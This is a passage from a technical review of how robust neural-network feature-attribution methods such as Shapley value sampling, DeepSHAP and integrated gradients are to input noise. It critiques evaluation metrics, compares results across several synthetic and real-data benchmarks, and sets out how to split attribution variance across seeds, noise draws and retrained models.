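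They conclude that any remaining score drop can't come from a shift in the data. This seems too strong, since the scheme probably reduces the problem without eliminating it. Even when training replaces 80% of the readings at random, an average of 20 of a burst's 100 readings survive. In the evaluation, a good attribution leads to the removal of a whole burst while most of the trace stays intact, and the network was rarely trained on such inputs.

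The size of some drops also suggests that the replacement values do more than remove information. On clean data, the Transformer's score drops for DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Shapley value sampling clustered near 1. If the network had only lost the bursts, it should score the two classes about equally, giving a drop of about one half. A drop near 1 means that it strongly favored the other class. For samples in class 0, this may be because the random values fluctuate quickly and resemble a high-frequency burst.

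Wei and colleagues describe the 2023 training scheme as the solution to unfamiliar inputs, but they don't say explicitly that they trained their own networks this way. If they used a different scheme, their score drops are harder to interpret.

### Skewness and kurtosis

An average score drop can hide large differences between samples. For DeepSHAP on clean data, replacing the top 15% of positively scored readings gave an average drop of 0.66. Wei and colleagues show two samples with a large drop, where the highest scores cluster in the bursts, and two with almost no drop, where the highest scores are spread over the whole trace.

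To measure this inconsistency, they calculate two properties of the distribution of score drops. Skewness describes how lopsided the distribution is, and excess kurtosis describes how much it combines a sharp peak with long tails:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2} - 3$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the average of the $i$-th power of each sample's difference from the mean. Skewness and kurtosis are both 0 for a normal distribution. If most score drops are near 1 and a few are much lower, skewness is strongly negative and kurtosis is high. The researchers treat this combination as the sign of a robust method.

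They compute both measures at each $k$, rescale them to run from 0 to 1 and take the area under each curve. They then subtract the skewness area from 1, so that higher is better for both.

These measures can be misleading, as four invented sets of score drops show:

| Score drops | Average | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 95% of samples, 0 in the rest | 0.95 | −4.1 | 15 |
| 0 in 95% of samples, 1 in the rest | 0.05 | 4.1 | 15 |
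| 1 in half of the samples, 0 in the rest | 0.50 | 0 | −2 |
| Spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.2 |

A method that nearly always succeeds has the same kurtosis as one that nearly always fails, so high kurtosis is a good sign only if the average drop is also high. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend checking the average first.

The method in the last row works on every sample, yet it scores worse on both skewness and kurtosis than the method in the first row, which fails completely on 5% of samples. Neither measure depends on the size of the drops, so both would stay the same if every drop in the first row were a tenth as large. The share of samples with a drop above, say, 0.5 would be easier to interpret.

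### The results

Wei and colleagues rescale each metric across the six methods, so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. They then average the results over four cases: clean data and data with noise at 20, 15 and 10 dB. The next table gives the area metric for the top-ranked readings, with the standard deviation across the four cases:

| Method | CNN | BiLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
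| Shapley value sampling | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.95 ± 0.06 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.13 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.16 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.21 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The averages for the other metrics are below. Each cell lists the CNN, the BiLSTM and the Transformer in that order.

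| Method | F1 | Skewness metric | Kurtosis metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.74, 1.00, 0.97 | 0.99, 1.00, 0.93 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.64 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.00, 0.39, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.44, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.03, 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55, 0.72, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.66, 0.48 | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61, 0.31, 0.73 | 0.69, 0.37, 0.58 | 0.09, 0.04, 0.30 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.52, 0.49, 0.61 | 0.68, 0.47, 0.45 | 0.07, 0.00, 0.19 |
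| KernelSHAP | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that Shapley value sampling is the most robust method after noise is added. It came first in 9 of the 12 combinations of metric and network.

One exception is F1 for the CNN, where DeepSHAP scored 1.00 and Shapley value sampling 0.74. The two were almost equally good at finding the most important readings, so DeepSHAP was probably better at identifying the least important ones. DeepLIFT also scored higher than integrated gradients on F1 for the CNN, though the two were almost equal on the area metric.

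The other two exceptions are KernelSHAP's kurtosis results for the CNN and the BiLSTM. Replacing KernelSHAP's top readings rarely affected the output, so its drops in score clustered tightly around zero, as with the method in the second row of the invented examples.

Integrated gradients scored about the same on all three networks, but DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP did much worse on the BiLSTM than on the other two. This is consistent with DeepLIFT's problems with the gates in recurrent networks.

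### What the averages can't show

The averages combine clean and noisy data, so they can't show whether results rise or fall as noise increases. For example, the integrated gradients result of 0.73 ± 0.07 for the CNN would fit a decline from 0.82 on clean data to 0.76, 0.71 and 0.63 as the noise increased, but it would fit the same values in reverse order equally well.

Rescaling removes still more information. Suppose three methods had areas of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 on clean data and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15 at 10 dB. Each would have lost half its area, but the rescaled results would be 1, 0.67 and 0 in both cases. Rescaling would hide even a severe effect of noise if the noise reduced every method's area by the same proportion.

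The rescaled results aren't comparable between networks either. In the 2023 study, which gives the original areas, Shapley value sampling had an area of 0.554 on the BiLSTM for the synthetic data. This becomes 1.00 after rescaling, because no other method did better on that network. DeepLIFT had a larger area on the Transformer, 0.652, but this becomes 0.50 after rescaling.

The standard deviations measure how much each method's result varied across the four cases, so they combine the effect of noise with differences between separately trained networks. They are not margins of error for the result at any one noise level.

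Even so, the standard deviation for DeepSHAP on the Transformer suggests that the method did much worse in one noisy case than in the others. No rescaled result can exceed 1, so four results with a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.25 must include one of about 0.4 to 0.5 and three close to 1. If the average includes the same clean results, the low result came from a noisy case, because DeepSHAP was the best method for the Transformer on clean data. Either noise or an unusual training run could have caused it. Results for each noise level would at least show whether it happened at 10 dB or at 20 dB.

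*InterpretTime* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the 2023 paper with different synthetic data, does give separate results. One of its datasets has no added noise, and in two others white noise replaces parts of the signal, so the noise has no set level in decibels. The area for Shapley value sampling was:

| Network | No added noise | First noisy dataset | Second noisy dataset |
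|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.873 |
| BiLSTM | 0.704 | 0.825 | 0.749 |
| Transformer | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

The noisy stretches did not consistently make the method worse. Each dataset had its own networks, so some of these differences may again come from training.

### The ranking without noise

If noise had a strong effect on which method works best, the averages from 2024 should differ from results on clean data. The areas in the 2023 study make a rough comparison possible. Rescaling them in the same way gives:

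| Method | CNN: clean, 2023 | CNN: average, 2024 | BiLSTM: clean, 2023 | BiLSTM: average, 2024 | Transformer: clean, 2023 | Transformer: average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
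| GradientSHAP | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two sets of results are similar for the CNN and the BiLSTM. They differ more for the Transformer, especially with GradientSHAP, but the two studies also used different Transformers and different versions of the task. Shapley value sampling therefore seems to perform well on these tasks in general, rather than being especially resistant to noise.

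Wei and colleagues also tested the six methods on real data from 20 public datasets, without adding noise, and found a similar pattern. DeepSHAP did best for the CNN, Shapley value sampling did best for the BiLSTM and the Transformer, and KernelSHAP had the lowest average performance on every dataset.

None of these experiments measures whether the same inputs stay important. Two attributions could select different halves of a burst and produce equal score drops with no top-k overlap. The synthetic data would allow a more direct check because the positions of the bursts are known. At each noise level, a researcher could calculate the share of the 200 highest-scored readings that fall inside the bursts. With random scores, this share would be about 10%.

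A low share wouldn't prove that the attribution was wrong, because, as Turbé and colleagues point out, a network may use only part of the informative stretch and may also use readings outside it. Finding out whether noise changes an explanation would also require a fixed-model test.

### Why KernelSHAP came last

KernelSHAP's result of 0.00 means only that it was the worst of the six methods in every case. The 2023 study is more informative because it includes a random ranking of the readings. On the synthetic data, the areas were:

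| Ranking | CNN | BiLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.407 |

Even without added noise, KernelSHAP's rankings were about as useful as random ones. They beat the random ranking in five of nine comparisons across three datasets and three networks, and the difference was never more than 0.05.

Another result in *InterpretTime* suggests that KernelSHAP's scores hardly depended on the network. The researchers measured how much of each method's positive score fell on real signal rather than on the stretches of white noise, and penalized methods for marking too many or too few readings. KernelSHAP got 0.80 for all three networks on one dataset and 0.61 for all three on the other. DeepLIFT ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 on the first dataset and from 0.70 to 0.92 on the second.

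KernelSHAP probably came last because it sampled too few coalitions. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Turbé and colleagues state how many they used, but both used Captum, whose default of 25 is far too few for 2,000 readings. If they kept that default, KernelSHAP's last place reflects the number of coalitions rather than its response to noise. Repeating the clean test with several thousand coalitions, or with time steps grouped into segments, would show whether this is the cause.

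## Other tests at controlled noise levels

Wei and colleagues knew where the bursts were in their signals but did not check whether the highest attribution scores fell on them. Other researchers have run that check on images, tabular data, audio and simulated brain signals, but they define noise so differently that a ranking of attribution methods from one test may not hold in another.

### Shapes in noisy images

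Clark and colleagues' XAI-TRIS benchmark covers all six methods and ten others. Each 64 × 64-pixel image contains one or two Tetris-like shapes, each made of four square blocks. The background is white noise, blurred noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, or a greyscale photograph.

In the simplest task, a model has to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. In a harder one, the shape moves and rotates at random. In a third, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in this respect. A fourth task multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the two.

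The researchers tried 20 mixing weights for each task and background, looking for one at which models reached an average accuracy of at least 80%. They then trained five models of each type on the chosen data. Converted to decibels as before, the chosen weights correspond to these signal-to-noise ratios:

| Task | Background | Weight of the shape | SNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes | White | 0.03 | −30 dB | 88–90% |
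| Fixed shapes | Correlated | 0.02 | −34 dB | About 100% |
| Moving shapes | White | 0.575 | 3 dB | 89–100% |
| Moving shapes | Correlated | 0.375 | −4 dB | About 100% |
| Matching shapes | White | 0.1 | −19 dB | About 100% |
| Matching shapes | Correlated | 0.1 | −19 dB | About 100% |

The first row is an extreme case. A shape covers only a sixteenth of the image, so the SNR inside it is about 12 dB higher than across the whole image, but typical noise values there are still about eight times as large as the shape's signal. Even an ideal classifier could reach only about 92% accuracy, so the trained models were close to that limit.

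At this noise level, an attribution method can find the shape without giving stable scores. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, each pixel's score is its weight times its value, and the value is nearly all noise. The shape can still stand out because its pixels have large weights. The scores for two images with the same shape and different noise would then both highlight the shape, but rank its pixels in almost unrelated orders.

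Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of each attribution score and measured, among other things, the share of the total that fell on the shapes. They used only images that all the suitable models had classified correctly. No method was consistently best, and results varied widely between tasks and models. For moving or matching shapes on correlated backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignores the model did better than nearly all the attribution methods.

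Attributions were usually worse on correlated backgrounds than on white noise, even though the models were at least as accurate on the correlated backgrounds. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest scores fall on the informative pixels. The researchers scored attributions at only one weight for each task and background, so they could compare types of noise but not measure how attributions change as noise increases.

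The software settings also limit the comparison between methods. The researchers used a baseline of zero and mostly Captum's default settings. With a single baseline, DeepSHAP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT. By default, KernelSHAP would sample about 25 coalitions for 4,096 pixels.

### Useful features among irrelevant ones

*ChaosMining* adds irrelevant features and leaves the useful ones clean. The researchers trained new models for each condition and tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with a baseline. They did not test any SHAP methods.

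For the tests on tabular data, the researchers wrote 15 formulas with 1 to 10 input features and trained small networks to predict the results. By default, each network also received 100 irrelevant features. The researchers measured top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that appear in the formula, where $k$ is the number of features in the formula. For a formula with ten features, random scores would give an overlap of about 9%.

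The plain gradient found the useful features most reliably, but integrated gradients came closer to its own exact values, which the researchers could calculate from the formulas. A linear model suggests why the gradient was better at finding useful features. Suppose 10 useful features have weights of 1, and imperfect training has left 100 irrelevant features with weights of 0.1. All the features vary around zero with the same standard deviation, and the baseline is zero. The gradient ranks all 10 useful features first. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply each weight by the feature's current value, so a useful feature near zero gets a low score, and on average only about 8 of the 10 rank in the top ten.

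Those low scores are correct, because a feature near its baseline contributes little to that output. The test treats the same features as important in every sample, which favours the gradient.

The attribution methods generally did better when the networks predicted better. Adding irrelevant features or errors in the training targets made predictions worse, while more training data improved them. If overlap falls as irrelevant features are added, the cause may therefore be the network rather than the attribution method.

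For images, the researchers pasted a 32 × 32 pixel photograph into a 224 × 224 pixel background, so the useful part covered 2% of the image. They drew the smallest rectangle around the highest-scored 2% of pixels and compared it with the true square. One stray pixel in a far corner can stretch this rectangle across most of the image, but the researchers blurred the attribution maps first, which would reduce the problem. The plain gradient usually did best on this test too. Two of the eight networks never learned the task, so there was no correct location for their attributions to highlight.

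In *ChaosMining*, all the methods did better with photographs of flowers as backgrounds than with random noise. This seems to contradict XAI-TRIS, where structured noise made attributions worse. The results probably differ because XAI-TRIS mixes the background with the shape, so surrounding pixels help a model estimate and subtract the noise inside the shape. In *ChaosMining*, the small photograph completely covers the background behind it, and the surrounding flowers contain no information about the small photograph.

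The sound test used ten channels, each with one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second. One channel contained a spoken word, and the other nine contained random noise or animal sounds. The researchers added up the absolute attribution scores in each channel to find the most important one. Integrated gradients did worse than the other methods on every network. The researchers suggest that its zero baseline may be unsuitable, or that the straight path from it to the input passes through unrealistic signals. When the word could be in any channel, none of the networks learned the task.

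### Simulated brain signals

Unlike *ChaosMining*, the study of simulated brain recordings by Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal adds noise to the useful signal itself. The researchers gave convolutional networks three tasks. The temporal task was to distinguish brief deflections by their timing, direction or source. The spectral task was to identify the frequency band of a short burst, and the spatial task was to tell whether activity came from the left or right side of the brain. The networks' accuracy fell as the noise grew:

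| SNR | Temporal task | Spectral task | Spatial task |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 dB | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 dB | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| −19 dB | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| −23 dB | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The researchers trained separate networks for each task and apparently for each noise level. They compared twelve methods that pass information backwards through the network, including only one of the six main methods, DeepLIFT.

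For the first two tasks, the researchers measured the share of the total score that fell on the simulated signal. DeepLIFT had the highest share in both, closely followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient × input. Every electrode picks up some activity from every source, so for the spatial task they compared the pattern of scores across electrodes with the true pattern. Grad-CAM did best on this measure, but its results worsened faster than those of other methods below about −19 dB.

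They also checked whether the attributions changed when they randomised the network's weights or trained it on randomly assigned labels. DeepLIFT's attributions changed substantially, as they should. The plain gradient located the signal fairly well, but its maps stayed similar after randomisation, so highlighting the right region isn't enough to show that a map depends on what the network has learned. *ChaosMining* did not include this check, so its good results for the gradient don't conflict with this finding.

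The results support using DeepLIFT with a convolutional network to locate a signal in very noisy recordings. They don't show whether it does better than integrated gradients or the SHAP methods, and they don't extend to the recurrent and attention networks on which DeepLIFT performed poorly in other studies.

### Bearing vibrations

We rarely know which features of a real recording should matter, but we can sometimes work them out from physics. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied vibrations from damaged machine bearings. When a ball passes over a crack in the bearing's outer ring, the impact makes the machine vibrate at several thousand cycles per second. In one dataset, these impacts came about 108 times per second. An engineer can therefore predict which pairs of frequencies should matter.

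CS-SHAP gives Shapley-style scores to such pairs instead of to single readings:

1. Split the signal into short overlapping windows and find how much power each frequency has in each window.
2. Measure how quickly the power at each frequency rises and falls over time.
3. Treat each combination of a vibration frequency and a repetition frequency as one feature.
4. Convert altered combinations back into an ordinary signal and run the original network on it.

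The last step allows the method to explain a network that takes raw readings without changing the network itself.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated vibrations with white Gaussian noise at 0 dB. A convolutional network distinguished a healthy machine and two types of fault with 99.98% accuracy. SHAP scores for single readings revealed little, because the impacts came at different times in each sample. Scores for frequency pairs matched the components the researchers had built into each class.

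Part of the advantage comes from how noise spreads over frequencies. White noise in 2,000 readings is divided among about 1,000 frequencies, while a steady vibration is concentrated in one or a few. If the two have equal total power, the vibration can be up to about 30 dB stronger than the noise at the vibration's frequency. Impacts spread over more frequencies, so their advantage is smaller.

Next, the researchers added noise to the real bearing recordings and explained the network's prediction for one recording of a bearing with a cracked outer ring. The network's predicted probability of the correct fault for this recording was 100% without noise and at 10 dB, 80% at 0 dB and 34% at −10 dB. The two expected frequency components became less distinct as noise increased, but the researchers could still see them at −10 dB.

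Much of this fading is expected from completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background set. If that average was about 25%, as four classes would suggest, the scores had to add up to 0.75 on the clean recording, 0.55 at 0 dB and 0.09 at −10 dB. The weaker colours on the map could therefore correctly reflect the less certain output. Dividing each map by its total would show whether the relative importance of the frequencies had changed.

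Chen and colleagues conclude that CS-SHAP is highly robust to noise. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one recording that they judged by eye. They also don't say whether they retrained the network at each noise level.

### Frequency scores under increasing noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, directly measured how attribution accuracy changes as noise grows. Their method, Fast Fourier Correlation (FFC), also scores frequencies. It holds the network fixed and adjusts the input to reduce the network's error, then compares the frequencies of the original and adjusted inputs. FFC gives a frequency a high score if the adjustment preserves or strengthens it.

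In one test, researchers generated a dataset in which each class had its own characteristic signal, added Gaussian noise and trained a simple network to recognise the classes. They then checked whether the top-scored features matched the true ones exactly. As the noise variance increased, attribution accuracy fell faster than the network's accuracy. The attributions were still more than 90% accurate at a variance of 5, although the signal's values ranged from −1.8 to 1.8. If the signal was a sine wave with that amplitude, the signal-to-noise ratio was about −5 dB.

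The earlier example of a linear model with 100 inputs had the same pattern. However, part of the gap here may come from the measures, since matching all the true features exactly is a stricter requirement than predicting the correct class.

Another of their tests added Gaussian noise to real images and measured the sensitivity of the resulting attributions, where lower is better. The researchers used standard networks already trained on ImageNet and did not retrain them. They also transformed the integrated-gradients maps into frequencies, keeping the strength of each frequency:

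| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, transformed into frequencies | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| FFC | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Applying a Fourier transform to the integrated-gradients maps and discarding the phase cut their sensitivity by almost half on ResNet-50. The transform alone preserves the relative distance between two maps, so the reduction probably came from discarding the phase, which encodes where each pattern is. Some of FFC's stability may likewise come from leaving out position. A frequency's score can stay the same while the important part of an image moves, so these figures don't show whether the same pixels stayed important.

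### Which results are comparable

The tests differ in both the source of the noise and the treatment of the model:

| Test | Source of noise | Model | Main methods covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Backgrounds mixed with shapes | Trained on the noisy images | All six |
| *ChaosMining* | Irrelevant features, pixels or channels | Trained for each condition | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
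| Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal | Pink and white noise in the recordings | Trained on the noisy recordings | DeepLIFT |
| Chen and colleagues, bearings | Noise added to recordings | Retraining not stated | SHAP applied to frequencies |
| Liu and colleagues, generated data | Gaussian noise added to signals | Retraining not stated | None |
| Liu and colleagues, images | Gaussian noise added to images | Fixed | Integrated gradients |

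Only the last test clearly measures what happens when a trained model receives a noisier input. It covers one of the six main methods and doesn't specify the noise in decibels. The tests that use models trained with noise are closer in design to the six-method test at 20, 15 and 10 dB, but most of their noise levels are much higher.

Comparisons between methods are safest within one test, on the same model and data, but even then the result can depend on the measure. In the example with 10 useful and 100 irrelevant features, about 80% of integrated gradients' ten highest scores go to useful features, but useful features receive only half of its total absolute score. A study reporting the first figure would make the method look much better than one reporting the second, although the scores are identical.

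### When the model uses the noise

Most of these tests treat a high score on a noisy input as an error, but the score may describe the model accurately. In the same example, the irrelevant features receive half of the total score because the model gives them weight. Together they cause about 9% of the variation in its output. An attribution method that ignored them would do better on the test but describe the model less accurately.

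A model can even need the noise to predict well. Suppose one pixel contains a useful signal plus background, $x_1 = s + n$, and its neighbour contains only the same background, $x_2 = n$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly by subtracting the background. With a baseline of zero, all six methods should give $x_1$ a score of $s + n$ and $x_2$ a score of $-n$, if KernelSHAP has enough coalitions. If the background has ten times the power of the signal, the score of $x_2$ is typically about three times as large in magnitude as $s$.

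Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the class by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in other inputs. The correlated backgrounds in XAI-TRIS create many such pixels, which could explain why models were so accurate on these backgrounds while attributions looked worse.

Clark and colleagues count scores on suppressors as errors. They argue that people often expect an explanation to identify features related to the outcome. A doctor with that expectation might conclude from a suppressor's score that a harmless part of a scan is a sign of disease. This is a good reason not to read attributions as evidence about the outcome, but the score for $x_2$ still correctly describes what the model computes.

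Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore separate the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model. They take the second as their standard. Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as wings and a tail. To find the true importance of a part, they remove it and measure the change in the model's output:

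$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without part $S_j$. The training data for this type of test also includes birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not unfamiliar to the model. The correct answer then doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because even a wrong prediction has causes.

The researchers make time series by tracing each silhouette and recording the distance from its centre to each point on the outline, which gives up to 1,251 steps. They also test a network on tabular data with three features. The next table shows how closely each method's scores matched the true importance, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

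| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

RISE scores inputs by hiding random parts of them and recording the model's output. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.89 on silhouettes, 0.63 on time series and 0.98 on tables. None of these tests added noise, so the results show only how well the methods described the models on clean data.

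Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed on time series because it treated each step as a separate feature. It may also have given nonzero scores to very few steps, which could happen if the software kept only a handful of features and set the other scores to zero. If the true importance is spread fairly evenly over the outline, nonzero scores on about nine of the 1,251 steps should give a match of 0.007.

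The gradient's result on tabular data was near-perfect because of how the researchers measured true importance. They lowered each feature by only a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP measure a different quantity, each feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero.

Even a standard based on the model therefore depends on how the researcher changes the input. Removing one part at a time can also miss features that duplicate each other. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both would have a true importance of zero by this standard, although each has a Shapley value of ½.

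When the signal is known, a researcher can test whether a model responds to noise. In XAI-TRIS, they could keep the shape, draw a new background and see whether the output changes. But if the model subtracts background as in the suppressor example, changing the background everywhere leaves the output at $s$, and the model would seem not to use the background. Changing only the pixels outside the shape would turn the output into $s + n - n'$, where $n'$ is the new background, and show that the model uses those pixels. This change would also break the correlation between neighbouring pixels that the model learned from, so part of the change in output could come from the image being unfamiliar.

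## What repeated runs show about variance

Suppose a researcher runs GradientSHAP once on an ECG trace and once on the same trace with added noise, and one reading's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. One run on each trace can't show whether the noise or the method's own random sampling caused the change. Repeated runs can, if the researcher varies one source of randomness while holding the others fixed.

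### Splitting the variance for one model

Let $a$ be the score of one reading, $\varepsilon$ the noise draw and $s$ the method's random seed. For a fixed model, the variance of a single run's score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[a \mid \varepsilon]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\bigl(\mathrm{Var}_s[a \mid \varepsilon]\bigr)$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of an attribution score across repeated runs is the sum of two parts. The first comes from input noise and is the variance, across noise draws, of the score averaged over seeds. The second comes from the estimator's own randomness and is the variance between reruns on the same noisy trace, averaged over noise draws.

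To estimate the two parts, a researcher would:

1. Make $D$ noisy copies of the trace, each with its own noise draw.
2. Run the attribution method $S$ times on each copy, with a new seed every time.
3. Compute the variance of the $S$ scores for each copy and average these variances. This gives the within-draw variance.
4. Average the $S$ scores for each copy and compute the variance of these $D$ means.
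5. Subtract the within-draw variance divided by $S$ from the variance of the means.

The last step is necessary because averaging $S$ runs reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove it. With 10 seeds per draw, a within-draw variance of 0.04 and a variance of 0.014 across draw means, sampling contributes $0.04/10 = 0.004$ to the variance of the means, and input noise accounts for the remaining 0.01. A single run then has a total variance of 0.05, 80% of it from sampling.

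Comparing one clean run with one noisy run is even less informative, because both contain sampling error. If that error is equally large on the clean trace, the difference between the runs has variance $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09$ and standard deviation 0.30. Two clean runs would differ with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the change from 0.5 to 0.8 would be unremarkable even without noise.

The researcher also needs repeated runs on the clean trace, because noise can shift the average score as well as spread the scores out. In the earlier model that sums squared readings, noise raises each reading's average score by $\sigma^2$, and the variance between noise draws doesn't include this shift.

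If the researcher reuses the same ten seeds for every noise draw, part of the sampling error is the same in every draw mean. That part doesn't add to the variance between the means, so the subtraction removes too much. In the example, if half of the within-draw variance came from this shared error, the estimate for input noise would be 0.008 instead of 0.01.

The split also helps to interpret the plateaus that Chiaburu and colleagues found when they reduced the input noise towards zero. They computed one explanation per noisy input, so their variance contains both parts. Running KernelSHAP with several seeds on each noisy input would show how much of its plateau comes from its own sampling. The gradient methods have no random step, so their whole plateau comes from differences between noise draws.

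### Adding retrained models

Retraining is a third source of variance. Networks trained on the same data can differ because of their random starting weights, the order of the training samples and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In a retrained-model test, the random draw of noise in the training data may also differ between networks.

The nested design extends naturally: train several networks, give each one several noise draws, and use several seeds per draw. The variance of the network averages then contains the effect of training plus what remains of the other two sources:

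$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{network means}) = \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{D\,S}$$

In the same example, with 10 noise draws per network, suppose the network averages have a variance of 0.0314. Noise contributes 0.001 of this and sampling contributes 0.0004, which leaves 0.03 for training. A single run on a single network then has a total variance of 0.08, of which 50% comes from sampling, 37.5% from training and 12.5% from the noise under study.

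The variance from training also helps in judging differences between noise levels. If the average score differs between 20 dB and 10 dB by no more than it typically differs between two networks trained at the same noise level, the experiment hasn't shown an effect of noise.

The amount of computation depends heavily on the method. Five networks, 10 draws and 10 seeds make 500 attributions per trace. For a trace of 2,000 readings, Shapley value sampling at Captum's default settings would need 25 million model calls. Integrated gradients has no random step, so it needs only one run per network and draw. With 50 steps each, those 50 attributions need only 2,500 gradient calculations.

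### How many repetitions are enough

A standard deviation from a few runs is very imprecise. The table shows the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate, if the scores are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution:

| Repetitions | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
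| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

With five repetitions, an estimated standard deviation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.14. If two methods have five repetitions each, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 repetitions each, a ratio of 1.45 is enough. Five is a common choice, and Wei and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both used it. Five runs make ten pairs to compare, but Hwang and colleagues point out that the pairs aren't independent because they share runs.

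Estimating the effect of input noise is even harder, because it requires subtracting one uncertain estimate from another. In the fixed-model example, 100 runs split into 20 draws with 5 seeds each would estimate the noise variance of 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.006. Using 10 draws with 10 seeds each gives 0.007, so the split matters less than the total number of runs. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take roughly 3,600 runs.

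These figures apply to one reading in one trace. A study that averages over 1,000 test traces, each with its own noise, can measure the average effect of noise precisely with few repetitions per trace. But if all 1,000 traces go through the same five networks, the study still has only five samples of the training randomness.

### A time-series test that mixes two sources

In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) tested explanations on trained time-series networks without retraining them. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to 1% of the input's, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB if the signal power excludes the mean. For each sample, they measured how much the attribution changed, divided that by the number of inputs and averaged over ten noise draws.

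They also explained the same networks in terms of frequencies. They put an inverse Fourier transform in front of each network to convert frequency inputs back into the time series it was trained on. The table gives the results for FordA, a dataset of engine noise, in units of $10^{-4}$. InceptionTime and ResNet are both convolutional networks.

| Method | InceptionTime: time | InceptionTime: frequency | ResNet: time | ResNet: frequency |
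|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 10.2 | 0.9 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2 | 1.0 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| GradientSHAP | 81.7 | 37.3 | 81.6 | 34.8 |
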